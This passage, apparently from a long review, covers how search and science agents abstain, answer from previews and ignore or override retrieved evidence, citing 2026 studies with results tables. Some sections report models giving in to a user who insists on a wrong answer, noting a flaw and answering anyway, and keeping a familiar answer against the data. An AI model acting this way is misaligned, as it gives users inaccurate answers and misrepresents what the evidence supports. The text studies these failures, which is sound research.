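The system uses past answers to learn how much weight to give the confidence estimate and the sufficiency label. It abstains when the estimated probability of a wrong answer exceeds a threshold, which the operator can set strictly for medicine and loosely for brainstorming. On one set of Wikipedia questions, adding the label to the confidence estimate improved the accuracy of the answers the system gave by over 10 points for Gemma and over 5 for Gemini at some thresholds. For Gemma on Musique, the label received a weight of zero, so adding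 it made no difference.

### Replaying a model's own wrong answer

An agent's context also contains its own earlier output, which may be wrong. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, November 2026) tested how this affects what four open models do when evidence is missing. It used the 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions that Li and colleagues used to compare terminal commands with embeddings.

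Each model first answered every question with no evidence. Whenever it gave a wrong answer, the researchers put that answer into a new conversation in one of three ways. It appeared as a hedged guess by the assistant, as a flat statement by the assistant ("The answer is …"), or as a claim by a user who was certain of it and asked for confirmation. A control version left it out. They combined these versions with four levels of evidence:

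- **None:** no documents.
- **Neutral:** documents that a keyword search ranked highly for the question, but which contained neither the right answer nor the model's wrong one.
- **Partial:** passages from documents that people had marked as evidence for the question, but without the answer itself.
- **Complete:** up to 3,000 words from the evidence documents, including the answer.

This gave 26,665 test conditions across 709 questions. The models abstained at these rates, averaged over the versions of the conversation:

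| Model | None | Neutral | Partial | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.5% | 57.8% | 42.6% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 2.0% | 41.8% | 27.9% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29.0% | 31.9% | 21.2% | 2.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Nemotron almost never abstained, regardless of the evidence provided. Its size does not explain this, because Qwen3.5 is only slightly larger yet abstained on over 40% of questions with neutral evidence. The other three models all abstained less with partial evidence than with neutral evidence. Some of those extra answers may have been reasonable, because partial evidence can support an inference.

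The low rates with no evidence partly result from the test's design. The test included only questions that the model had already chosen to answer without evidence, and the model's wrong answer was always in the conversation.

Gemma was much less cautious when the conversation already contained a confident wrong answer. With neutral evidence and no earlier answer, it abstained on 383 questions. When the wrong answer had been stated earlier without hedging, it abstained on 190 of those questions and repeated the wrong answer on 160. A scaffold that keeps an agent's early guesses in the context may therefore make it much less cautious.

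With complete evidence, the flat statement lowered accuracy by two points or less for Gemma, Qwen3.5 and gpt-oss. Nemotron's accuracy fell from 73.2% to 57.2%, with 102 correct answers lost and 18 gained. When the user insisted on the wrong answer, Nemotron's accuracy fell to 40.3%. gpt-oss's accuracy also fell, from 94.9% to 82.4%, but it abstained more often (8.3%) than it agreed with the user (4.7%). The user had asked for confirmation, so some of those abstentions may just be refusals to confirm.

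Pagadala and colleagues then gave Qwen3.5 and Nemotron a search tool and tried to help them. Each search returned five titles with short previews, and the agent could open pages for up to 20 rounds. On about 25 questions per model, with and without the wrong answer in the conversation, two changes had these effects:

| Change from ordinary search | Qwen3.5 accuracy | Nemotron accuracy |
|---|---|---|
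| A page containing the answer listed first | +22.0 points | +10.0 points (possibly chance) |
| The decisive passages placed in the context | +57.1 points | +26.0 points |

Listing the right page first helped less because the agents opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of those runs. In a related test on 100 questions, returning 20 results per search instead of five raised recall of the right documents by 8.6 points, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

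Nemotron also failed to answer in some runs where the decisive passages were in its context from the start. In 19 of 51 such runs, it kept searching until it reached the limit, then returned no text when asked for a final answer. It was correct in 21 of the 26 runs with a readable answer. Without search tools, it answered correctly from the same passages in 93 of 104 attempts, so having the tools seems to have made it less likely to give a final answer.

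An empty reply should not count as abstention, because the user learns nothing from it about the evidence. The samples are small and these four models are weaker than the best available in December 2026, so the rates won't generalize. But the same tests would work on any agent, and they separate failures that a single accuracy score would combine.

### Precision, accuracy and coverage

Once an agent can abstain, describing its performance takes more than one number:

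- **Coverage** is the share of questions that it answers.
- **Precision** is the share of its answers that are correct.
- **Accuracy** is the share of all questions that it answers correctly, so an abstention counts against it.

These are related by a simple formula:

accuracy = coverage × precision

On the LitQA2 biology questions, PaperQA2 chose "insufficient information" 21.9% of the time. When it did answer, it was correct 85.2% of the time. Skarlinski and colleagues measured its accuracy across all questions at 66.0%, so it answered about 12% of them incorrectly.

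The people who took the same test had similar accuracy (67.7%) but lower precision (73.8%). They must therefore have answered about 92% of the questions and got about 24% of all questions wrong, twice as many as PaperQA2. They would still rank slightly ahead of PaperQA2 on accuracy alone.

*EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) reran 91 of these questions in July with GPT-5.4 and no answer options. The model had instructions to answer from the retrieved evidence or abstain.

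| Source of evidence | Coverage | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (memory only) | 100% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Web search | 92.3% | 76.2% | 70.3% |
| Librarian, a search layer for life-science papers | 95.6% | 82.6% | 78.9% |

With web search, this works out to 64 right answers, 20 wrong ones and seven abstentions. GPT-5.4 abstained on about a quarter of the questions it did not answer correctly, whereas PaperQA2 abstained on nearly two-thirds. The comparison is rough because PaperQA2 was given "insufficient information" as an answer option. Still, better retrieval and a newer model raised accuracy but did not make the agent any better at abstaining when it should.

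### When is an answer worth the risk?

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer costs c, and an abstention earns 0. If the chance of being right is p, the expected value of answering is:

p · 1 − (1 − p) · c

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, when:

p > c / (1 + c)

If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, the agent should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. If the penalty is nine times the reward, the agent should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. Acharya and colleagues' threshold for releasing results, a one-in-six chance of error, follows from the same rule when the penalty is five times the reward.

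Suppose there is an 80% chance that the passage giving K-17's IC50 without naming the species refers to the human enzyme. If the chemist can easily repeat the experiment, c might be 1, and the agent should answer. But if the chemist has only enough K-17 for one attempt, they might set c at 9. Answering is then worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so the agent should abstain.

The agent can do better still by reading the paper's methods section, if that would identify the species. If the search subtracts 0.05 from its score, and the agent then answers in the 80% of cases where the enzyme is human and abstains in the rest, the expected value is 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75, which is higher than for either guessing or abstaining without the search.

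The rule also allows comparisons between systems. Per 100 questions, PaperQA2 scores about 66 − 12c and the people about 68 − 24c, where c is the penalty for a wrong answer as a fraction of the credit for a right one. PaperQA2 scores higher when c is more than about a seventh, which must be true of nearly all research.

Knowing p is difficult because the agent needs its chance of being right on a particular question, and a precision of 85.2% is an average over easy and hard ones. A model's stated confidence can help, as it did in selective generation, but someone has to check it against past results before relying on it.

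### Recent tests of abstention

Current models differ most in a test without retrieval. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research papers, with "I abstain from answering" as one of the options. They then replaced the right option with another wrong one and asked again. The first three columns below are approximate values derived from the scores they report.

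| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Abstained after the right option was removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56% | 38% | 6% | 10% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 52% | 48% | 0% | 2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 19% | 36% | 47% |
| ChatGPT Astra | 34% | 3% | 63% | 74% |

Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention in the third column as false, because a right option was available. That is harsh, since the models had no papers to consult and many of the findings are obscure. ChatGPT Astra gave fewer right answers than Terra but hardly any wrong ones. By the rule above, Astra is the better choice if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 0.4 times the credit for a right one.

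More worryingly, removing the right option raised abstention by only five points on average, and the rise was statistically clear for only two of the eight models, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra. Terra chose the right answer about half the time when it was available, but almost always chose a wrong one, rather than abstaining, when it was removed. No Arctic expert checked the questions, so some "wrong" options may be defensible, but that could hardly explain a result this large.

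Sometimes the evidence is missing because the question assumes something false. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested this with questions about BBC stories from the same day in February. In one, the article described the nine victims of an avalanche, but the question asked about the six survivors. One option matched the article's description of the victims, and another was "Insufficient information to answer". Four chatbots with web search had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions. On 100 questions with a false premise, they did much worse:

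| Chatbot | Noticed the false premise | Correct final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

Claude 4.5 Sonnet often identified the problem in its reasoning and then chose one of the substantive options anyway. The paper is unclear about what counted as correct, because its main text accepts either abstaining or recovering the true facts, while a figure caption accepts only abstaining. The gap between the two columns is therefore hard to interpret, but GPT-5 clearly scored low on both. The same kind of problem arises when a chemist asks for K-17's IC50 "in the 2025 human trial" but the trial was in mice.

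### Does searching make abstention harder?

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions asked about unknown facts, contained a false premise, or left out something essential, as in "What is the capital of Georgia?", which doesn't specify the country or the US state. With search, average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the rate at which models correctly declined to answer unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell by about 2.5 points on average, so the harm from search was modest for most of them.

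Whether a model abstains depends more on what the search returns. On unanswerable questions, six models abstained in 89% to 99% of cases when every retrieved document indicated that the question had no answer, but in only 16% to 20% when every document seemed to support an answer. Only 13% to 22% of the documents the searches returned indicated that a question had no answer. Scientific literature probably has the same imbalance, because few papers report that nobody has measured something.

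### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to give the model an explicit option to abstain. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a research assistant for small groups, reports, citing a medical benchmark called MedAbstain, that such an option helped far more than a larger model or a cleverer prompt. It doesn't always work, since all eight models in the Arctic results had that option and two almost never used it.

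Xie and colleagues compared several ways of encouraging abstention, averaged over six models:

| Remedy | Correct on answerable questions | Correct abstention on unanswerable ones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% |
| An instruction that abstaining is acceptable | 69.9% | 60.2% |
| Examples of good abstentions in the prompt | 69.6% | 63.4% |
| The model first judges whether the question is answerable | 69.9% | 61.5% |
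| Documents saying there is no answer, added to the collection | 70.9% | 53.8% |

The examples gained 13.2 points on unanswerable questions and lost 1.8 on answerable ones. If a correct abstention and a correct answer are worth the same, and u is the share of unanswerable questions, the examples pay off when:

13.2 · u > 1.8 · (1 − u), or u > 0.12

They are worth including if more than about one question in eight has no answer. Some losses in accuracy are larger than the average, though. The instruction alone lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on answerable questions by 5.5 points. The gains may also be smaller in research, because a missing IC50 is harder to recognise than an unanswerable question about who will win a future World Cup.

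Another approach is to check during the search whether there is enough evidence, and to keep searching if there isn't. *EMBL AI Librarian* describes ProClaim, a system that checks claims about how proteins interact. ProClaim extracts the relevant facts from the papers it finds, then uses a classifier to judge whether they are enough for a verdict. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the same search services, ProClaim agreed with experts on 75% of 419 claims, compared with 51% for a single prompt that gave a verdict straight away. When Librarian supplied the evidence, agreement was 80% for ProClaim and 66% for the single prompt. ProClaim differs from the single prompt in more than its sufficiency check, so the check may not explain all of the improvement.

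Agents need a rule for when to stop searching. When Xie and colleagues raised o4-mini's search limit from 0 to 19, its accuracy on answerable questions peaked at about seven searches, while its ability to abstain kept getting worse. *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (2026) proposes a final check for agents that reach their limit with evidence still missing. The agent assesses the evidence once more and abstains if key parts of the question remain unsupported and recent searches have added little. This check would at least replace Nemotron's empty replies with a statement of what is missing.

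*MuninAI* is stricter and requires the model that reads the documents to quote a supporting sentence before it can answer. This rule would suit the IC50, which Paper A states directly. The 16.5 mg is calculated, so the agent would have to quote a supporting sentence for each input to the calculation.

Strict instructions seem to work well when the evidence is entirely absent. Skarlinski and colleagues wrote 42 claims in their own fields that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported on. A system built on PaperQA2 correctly reported a lack of evidence for 98% of them. *A Reproducible Benchmark and Evidence-Retrieval Software Framework for Silicon Detector R&D Literature* (2026) describes an assistant for detector physics that declined all 12 questions that could not be answered from its collection. Twelve questions are too few to rule out a failure rate of 20%, and neither test covers the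 harder case of partial evidence.

Training a model to abstain can make it abstain less. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small model, on 2,000 questions with retrieved text. In 400 cases where the context was insufficient, they replaced the right answer with "I don't know". On Musique, the share of questions on which the model abstained fell from 11.8% to 2.2%, and the share it got wrong rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. Fine-tuning on ordinary answers alone had removed abstention altogether, so the 400 examples only slightly offset the effect of the other 1,600, which taught the model to always answer.

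Reinforcement learning can reward abstention more directly, but it can also discourage it. Wilcox and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark, as finding that training for reasoning can make models more likely to force an answer. A reward that gives zero for both wrong answers and abstentions would have this effect, because a guess would never score lower than an abstention. Subtracting c for a wrong answer fixes this. *EARS* (2026) describes Abstain-R1, a method that rewards a model both for abstaining on an underspecified request and for asking a useful follow-up question. In the K-17 case, the model could ask the chemist which species the experiment uses.

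## Why do agents ignore evidence they have already retrieved?

Suppose the chemist's search works, and Paper A, with its IC50 of 8.0 µM, is among the results. The agent can still answer 5 µM. A better search engine would not have prevented this, because the evidence was already there. It can go missing in at least four places between the search results and the answer:

| Where the evidence is lost | In the K-17 example | What the log of tool calls shows |
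|---|---|---|
| The agent never opens the source | It answers from the preview of an older paper | No request to open Paper A |
| The agent opens the source but misses the passage | It takes a different number from Paper A | Paper A's text in the context |
| Parametric knowledge outweighs the passage | It notes the 8.0 µM, then gives a value it learned in training | The same, perhaps with the 8.0 µM in the model's reasoning |
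| The agent loses track of the passage later | It records the IC50, then confuses the two enzymes thirty steps on | Early steps mention the passage and later ones don't |

Only the first of these is easy to see in a log. To tell the others apart, researchers usually have to change one thing and rerun the agent.

### Answers from search previews

In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff that developers had reported for any of the models used. The facts cover drug labels, company finances, athlete transfers, deaths, executive changes and the reclassification of chemicals as carcinogens. Each has an old value and a current one, so an outdated answer is easy to recognise. Without search, GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, answered 24 of 103 open questions correctly.

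In one run from August, the team asked Luna whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. Luna searched once, opened none of the 18 results and answered yes, citing PayPal's website.

The team tested Luna with OpenAI's own web search, then tested Luna and six open-model configurations with "frozen" search. In frozen search, every model received the same ten results for a given fact and could open up to five pages. The results always included a page with the current value. The accuracy column covers plain questions and leaves out abstentions, while the other column pools all prompt types.

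| Model | Search | Answered without opening a page | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Native | 53.6% | 93.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Frozen | 9.9% | 91.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Frozen | 13.4% | 94.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Frozen | 2.6% | 92.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Frozen | 7.9% | 95.4% |
| gemma-4-31b | Frozen | 64.6% | 92.0% |
| gemma-4-31b with reasoning | Frozen | 56.5% | 89.6% |
| qwen3-8b | Frozen | 76.0% | 85.8% |

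In the frozen runs, 6.4% of answers based only on previews were outdated, compared with 1.7% when the model opened a page without citing it and 1.3% when it cited a page it had opened. Answers based only on previews also more often cited a page that contradicted them (6.4% against 2.3%).

These results don't prove that opening pages prevents errors. The weakest model, qwen3-8b, also opened the fewest pages, so part of the gap may reflect differences in ability between models. Luna opened far fewer pages with native search than with frozen search but was about as accurate, perhaps because each native search returned 23 results on average and Luna could change its query.

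The effect of relying on previews also depends heavily on the subject. Among the open models, 20.2% of sports answers from previews alone were outdated, compared with 1 of 48 when the model cited a page it had opened. For about 70% of the athletes, at least one preview still named the old club. Previews of drug labels almost never contained the old wording, but they contained the new wording for only 8% of the facts. Scientific papers are probably more like the drug labels. None of the previews in the K-17 example contained an IC50, so an agent that read only the previews would have had no basis for giving a value.

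The same prompts tended to produce outdated answers in both settings. On prompts where Luna had given an outdated answer with native search, 13% of frozen runs did too, compared with 5% on prompts where it had not. Rates in ordinary use may be higher, because most prompts required a fixed answer line, and adding that line in a test without search reduced Luna's acceptance of false claims by 17.5 points.

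### Putting the page in front of the model

To see whether reading the page would have helped, Walters and colleagues took 50 false claims that a player was still at a former club. They gave three models no evidence, the usual search results, or the player's current Wikipedia page in the prompt. The models accepted the false claim this often:

| Model | No evidence | Search results | Page in the prompt |
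|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31b | 25 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 of 30 | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| qwen3-8b | 1 of 50 | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

For gemma, the problem was clearly the failure to open a page. It opened no page in any of its 14 failures with search, and it made no mistakes when the page was in the prompt. Pagadala and colleagues likewise found large gains from placing decisive passages in the context. But putting the right page in the prompt also removes nine other results, some of which name the old club.

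Qwen3-8b showed the strangest pattern, accepting only one false claim without evidence but 16 with search results. It may have accepted so few without evidence because it could answer that it was unable to verify the claim. Old knowledge overriding new evidence can't fully explain its errors, so the search results must have contributed. Even with the right page in the prompt, it was wrong eight times.

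An agent usually sees the question before the retrieved pages, so a long page can separate the question from the agent's answer. The team tested this with a harder task, finding the one outdated line in a short list of facts. They re-ran 157 failed attempts, repeating the full prompt after each page the model opened. Of these, 41 (26%) succeeded, with rates ranging from 1 of 22 for gemma-4-31b to 4 of 7 for the same model with reasoning. Some might have succeeded on a second attempt without the repeated prompt. Still, repeating the question takes so little compute that it's probably worth doing.

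### Old and new answers, layer by layer

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and only the last one produces the output. The logit lens converts an earlier layer's internal state into scores for possible next words, as if that layer were the last. Walters and colleagues used it and a related method, the Jacobian lens, to follow the old and new clubs through three open models.

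Each prompt began with a list of facts that named the old club, and a second version added the player's current Wikipedia page. The team measured how much the page changed each club's score:

Δ_new = score(new club, with page) − score(new club, without page)

Δ_old = score(old club, with page) − score(old club, without page)

For the footballer Anthony Gordon, who had moved from Newcastle United to Barcelona, the page raised Barcelona's score in one late layer of qwen3-8b by 15.59 and lowered Newcastle's by 5.96. The model answered Barcelona. These are the average logit-lens changes over the upper third of the layers, which are comparable only within a row:

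| Model | Δ_new, correct | Δ_new, failed | Δ_old, correct | Δ_old, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31b | +19.0 | +5.7 | −21.2 | −0.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +2.3 | +0.9 | −2.4 | −0.8 |
| qwen3-8b | +9.5 | +3.4 | −7.4 | −2.4 |

Even in the failures, the page had an effect, but it was too weak to change the answer. The page raised the new club's score but lowered the old club's score much less than in the successes, and in gemma hardly at all. In qwen3-8b's failures, the new club was typically ahead early in the upper layers, but the old club overtook it near the end.

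The experiment can't separate the effect of the model's training from the effect of the prompt, which itself stated that Gordon played for Newcastle and so left the model with two conflicting texts in its context. The sample is also small, with nine failures for gemma and 13 for qwen3-8b. Near the final layer, the readings matched the model's actual answer about 85% of the time. The team used only sports transfers, because club names are short. Because they did not alter the internal states to see whether the answer changed, the results describe what happens inside some failures but don't establish the cause.

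### A simulation report that nobody opens

Agents can also skip the output of their own tools. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 158 multiple-choice questions using PHREEQC, a program that simulates water chemistry. Some runs put the simulator's report directly in the context, while others gave the agent a table of contents and left it to open the relevant lines.

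With the table of contents, GPT-5.4 did not open the report in 42% of runs, GPT-5.1 in 53% and GPT-5.2 in 60%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped it in about 10%. The GPT models mostly answered from a second file that they had told the simulator to write, which showed the same results with more digits. In one run, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the agent's own file gave 2.75065. The agent truncated the longer value and chose 2.750, one of the wrong options.

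To test whether the way the report was delivered made the difference, Zhang and colleagues stopped GPT-5.2 after its first successful simulation, then continued the same run with either the report or the table of contents in the context. The model answered 71.2% correctly with the report and 61.8% with the table of contents.

Telling the agents how to round did not help, but telling them that the report was the authoritative file and to copy the value from it almost eliminated the skipping. Accuracy rose from 73.4% to 81.6% for GPT-5.4 and from 53.8% to 61.7% for GPT-5.1. The wrong options often differed from the right one only in the last digit, so the test exaggerates how much this habit would matter to a chemist measuring pH. But sometimes the agent's own file contained a different quantity altogether, and answering from that file would matter in any setting.

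### When the model already knows an answer

An agent can have evidence in its context and analyse it correctly without changing its answer. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested this on recent models with 18 questions about gene activity in single cells. They edited the data files to remove the evidence for the right answer or to make it support a different option.

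In one run, the gene PECAM1 had been deleted from the data. The agent noticed that it was missing, but chose it anyway as the only option left. The three Claude models tested, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, scored an average of 95% with the original data and 83% with no data. When the data pointed to a different answer, the models followed it in only 61% of runs. The two GPT-5.6 models did about the same.

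For ten of the questions, the most informative test replaced every gene name with a meaningless code. The data still supported the same answers, but the models could no longer use what they knew about the genes. Their accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, while their accuracy with data barely changed. The Claude agents followed reversed data in 93% of runs, up from 58%. They could evidently analyse the data well enough, so their knowledge of the genes is the best explanation for most of the earlier failures. Coding the names also removes other clues, so that knowledge may not be the whole explanation.

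Sticking with a familiar answer isn't always wrong. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) gives the standard rule, that evidence should win when:

log [P(data | new) / P(data | old)] > log [P(old) / P(new)]

If an agent starts out 95% sure of the familiar answer and gives the alternative 5%, the data must be more than 19 times as likely under the alternative to change its mind. A biologist might reasonably suspect mislabelled samples before abandoning a well-known marker gene, but would mention the conflict. In most of the runs where the agents kept the familiar answer, they never mentioned one. The agents also had no answer option for insufficient data. They could state separately that the data didn't settle the question, and the Claude agents did so in 35% of the runs with the evidence removed, but in 84% of those they gave the original answer anyway. Adding an "insufficient data"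 option more than halved how often they gave the original answer in such runs, but did not fix the reversed cases.

K-17 is invented, so a model's training data would contain little about it. The danger is greater with a well-studied drug, because the model may reproduce a textbook IC50 from its training data instead of using the new measurement the chemist supplied.

### Keeping a list of open questions

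Questions that take several steps give an agent more chances to go wrong. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval Failure*, describe an agent that had to find who married the publisher of *The North Star*, an abolitionist newspaper. The publisher was Frederick Douglass, but the first search brought up William Cooper Nell, who only wrote for the paper. The agent spent its remaining searches on Nell's marriage, although the collection contained a passage about Douglass's wife.

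The team calls this search drift. A necessary passage never turns up, though the retriever might have found it if the agent had searched for it. This looks like a retrieval failure, but if the same retriever finds the passage when the agent searches differently, the passage was retrievable.

One remedy is a running list, or register, of what the agent still has to find out. After one search, the agent writes the list from the question and the results. Each item has a status (pending, active, resolved or retired), a note and supporting passages. The agent then searches for one open item at a time, and answers the question when no open items remain or its search budget runs out. Ordinary code keeps every open item on the list unless the model explicitly retires it, and prevents the model from erasing supporting passages.

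In the chemist's case, the list might hold the IC50 for the human enzyme and the molar mass of the free base. The first item should stay open if the agent has found only a passage about the mouse enzyme.

The team compared the same agent with and without the register on 1,000 questions from MuSiQue, using the small model GPT-4o-mini. They assigned each wrong answer to one cause:

| Cause of the wrong answer | Without the register | With the register |
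|---|---|---|
| A required passage never retrieved | 382 | 234 |
| Faulty reasoning, or an item marked resolved too early | 52 | 138 |
| Abstention | 36 | 70 |
| Answer contained the right text, but the judge rejected it | 81 | 91 |
| Total | 551 | 533 |

The number of errors in the first row fell from 382 to 234, but the total hardly changed. Part of the fall may also come from the labels. If the register marked an item as resolved without the passage it needed, the error was counted in the second row. The version without a register never marked items as resolved, so its errors of this kind stayed in the first row. If all 138 errors in the second row were like this, the true fall would be only ten. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the labels affect the comparison, but do not say by how much.

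In the main results, accuracy rose from 44.9% to 50.2%, a larger gain than the 18 fewer errors in this table would produce. With a different embedding model, it rose only from 42.3% to 42.8%. The gain was much larger on 2WikiMultiHopQA, another set of multi-step questions, where accuracy rose from 59.8% to 74.3% with about the same amount of retrieved text. The register nearly doubled the cost per MuSiQue question, from 0.34 to 0.64 cents.

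A list like this seems a good way to stop an agent forgetting what it was looking for. But it doesn't ensure that a passage really settles an item, because the same model makes that judgement.

### 25,000 runs of scientific agents

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, April 2026), the broadest study of these failures in science, ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight domains. Four involved following a known procedure: simulating molecules, building surfaces for catalysis, training machine-learning models, and operating an atomic force microscope. Three required forming and testing hypotheses to identify an unknown molecule from its spectra, the ions in a solution, or the layout of a hidden electrical circuit. The eighth, planning how to synthesise a molecule, fell between these two types.

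The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b. Each ran in two scaffolds, a ReAct loop with written thoughts and an ordinary tool-calling loop.

The team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 annotate about 620 selected ReAct runs to study how the agents reasoned. It first labelled each step as a hypothesis, a test, evidence, a judgement or a commitment to an answer. It then linked steps to each other, for example a piece of evidence to the judgement it informed. Evidence counted as ignored if it had no link to any later step.

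By this measure, agents ignored evidence in 68% of runs. They stated a hypothesis without testing it in 53%, and revised their hypotheses because of contrary evidence in only 26%. In one run, an agent retrieved 20 possible structures for an unknown molecule, including the right one, and then guessed at structures without using the list. In another, the agent wrote that its proposed molecule was wrong because the molecule should produce a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measurement showed three, but it still submitted that proposal.

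The 68% is easy to misread. As Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* correctly reports, it means that an agent ignored evidence at least once. If each result has a chance q of going unused, independently of the others, the chance of at least one unused result among n is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a run returns ten results, each needs only about an 11% chance of going unused for 68% of runs to have at least one unused result. Agents that gather more evidence have more chances to leave some of it unused, and some unused results are surely harmless. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best performer, tended to make the most tool calls and had an unused result in 81% of runs, compared with 77% for GPT-4o and 35% for gpt-oss-120b. Unused results were also more common in known procedures (82% of runs) than in hypothesis-driven work (60%), though agents did better on the procedures.

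The annotation method may also have inflated the figure. Under its instructions, the annotator had to label every tool output as evidence, so even a confirmation that a file had been copied could count as ignored. It also had to leave out any link it was unsure of. It read each run in overlapping windows of 20 messages, so it could easily miss a result that the agent used much later.

Claude was both the annotator and one of the tested models, so its annotations could be biased. It did not obviously favour itself, since its own runs had the highest rate of ignored evidence. Human experts agreed with 95.7% of its annotations in a sample of 25 runs, but they seem to have reviewed the labels and links that Claude had produced. That is a weak test of whether it missed any, and the 68% figure depends on links being absent. The paper's appendix also gives inconsistent rates of ignored evidence,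 with 88% for both Claude and GPT-4o in the text but 81% and 77% in the table.

The individual examples are convincing, and the problem is clearly common. The exact percentage deserves much less trust.

### Do scaffolds matter?

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better scaffolds can't fix these problems and that developers will have to train models to reason differently.

One is statistical. They first gave the models separate questions about the knowledge and reasoning that each domain requires, and estimated each model's ability θ from its answers:

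P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp[−a(θ − b)])

Here b is the difficulty of a question and a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. They then used these abilities, along with domain, task scope, scaffold and tool description length, to predict success on the full tasks. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation, the scaffold for 1.5% and description length for 0.1%.

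Such shares depend on what a study compares. The three models were very different, while the two scaffolds were versions of the same simple loop. Comparing a scaffold with a copy of itself would give a share of zero, even if other scaffolds performed very differently. The team says the scores show what minimal scaffolds achieve, a much narrower claim than the paper's conclusion. Both scaffolds also shortened earlier tool outputs to 100 characters when the context filled up, so in long runs the scaffold itself could have removed evidence.

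The other argument comes from an experiment that gave agents part of an earlier run. The team collected successful and failed runs of the same tasks, then started new runs from either the first one or two steps of an old run or all but its last one or two steps. The scaffold repeated the old tool calls to get current results, and the agent continued from there.

In the machine-learning tasks, giving the agent one or two steps from a successful run was enough to beat the normal success rate. In identifying molecules and ions, early steps didn't help, and success rose sharply only when the agent received nearly the whole run. When the agent received a nearly complete failed run in those two domains, success fell to 12% or less.

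This result supports the conclusion that a good start is not enough, which is weaker than the team's conclusion that even extreme help from a scaffold can't repair poor reasoning. The first steps of a successful run may just list the available reagents, which any agent would do. The later steps had a large effect in both directions, which shows that what is in the context matters a great deal. The experiment also measured whether agents solved the task, not whether they used the evidence.

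Results from other studies suggest that scaffolds do matter. In Rawat and Flek's cosmology tests, giving CMBAgent access to documentation raised its score from 0.15 to 0.85. Longer tool descriptions made almost no difference in the April study, but its tools were built for the tasks and probably easy to use from a short description. CAMB, however, has settings that an agent can't guess. Documentation helps when it contains something the agent needs and doesn't know, and the instruction to use the PHREEQC report worked for much the same reason.

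Some scaffolds also control how the agent uses evidence. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes one that requires the agent to link every change of belief to a specific piece of evidence. Agents that only planned their work made no explicit belief revisions, while agents in this scaffold made them in both directions. These links make the reasoning easier to check, though an agent can still record a reason that did not influence it.

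The April conclusion is based on older models, GPT-4o from 2024 and two others from 2025, so their rates are a poor guide to agents in December 2026. But the problem also appears in newer models. The much newer Claude and GPT models in Zhang and Li's tests also kept answers that the data no longer supported. Sonnet 5 answered every question correctly with the original data, yet followed reversed data less often than the smaller Haiku 4.5 (52% against 72%). With so few questions this may not be a real trend, but it gives no reason to expect that greater capability alone will fix the problem.

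The base model probably matters more when an agent has to weigh evidence against what it already knows. A scaffold has more control over whether the agent opens a source and keeps track of what it found, because ordinary code can enforce both. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference with search tools that had stopped returning anything useful. Where the researchers recorded the agents' judgements, the agents called the results useless 97% to 100% of the time, but most rarely stopped searching. Stating a stopping rule in the prompt only partly worked. The agents stopped in line with their own judgements only when the scaffold made them answer after five useless results in a row.

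## What happens when retrieved evidence is wrong, outdated or contradictory?

An agent can open the right page, read it carefully and still give a wrong answer, because the page itself is misleading. Nobody needs to have intended this, and text that someone plants on purpose is a separate problem. In the K-17 example, the evidence could mislead the agent in at least six ways:

| Kind of evidence | Example | What would reveal the problem |
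|---|---|---|
| Retracted paper | The journal withdrew Paper A last year | The retraction notice |
| Superseded value | A correction changed 8.0 µM to 0.8 µM | The correction notice |
| Early preprint | The preprint gives 12 µM and the published paper 8.0 µM | A link to the later version |
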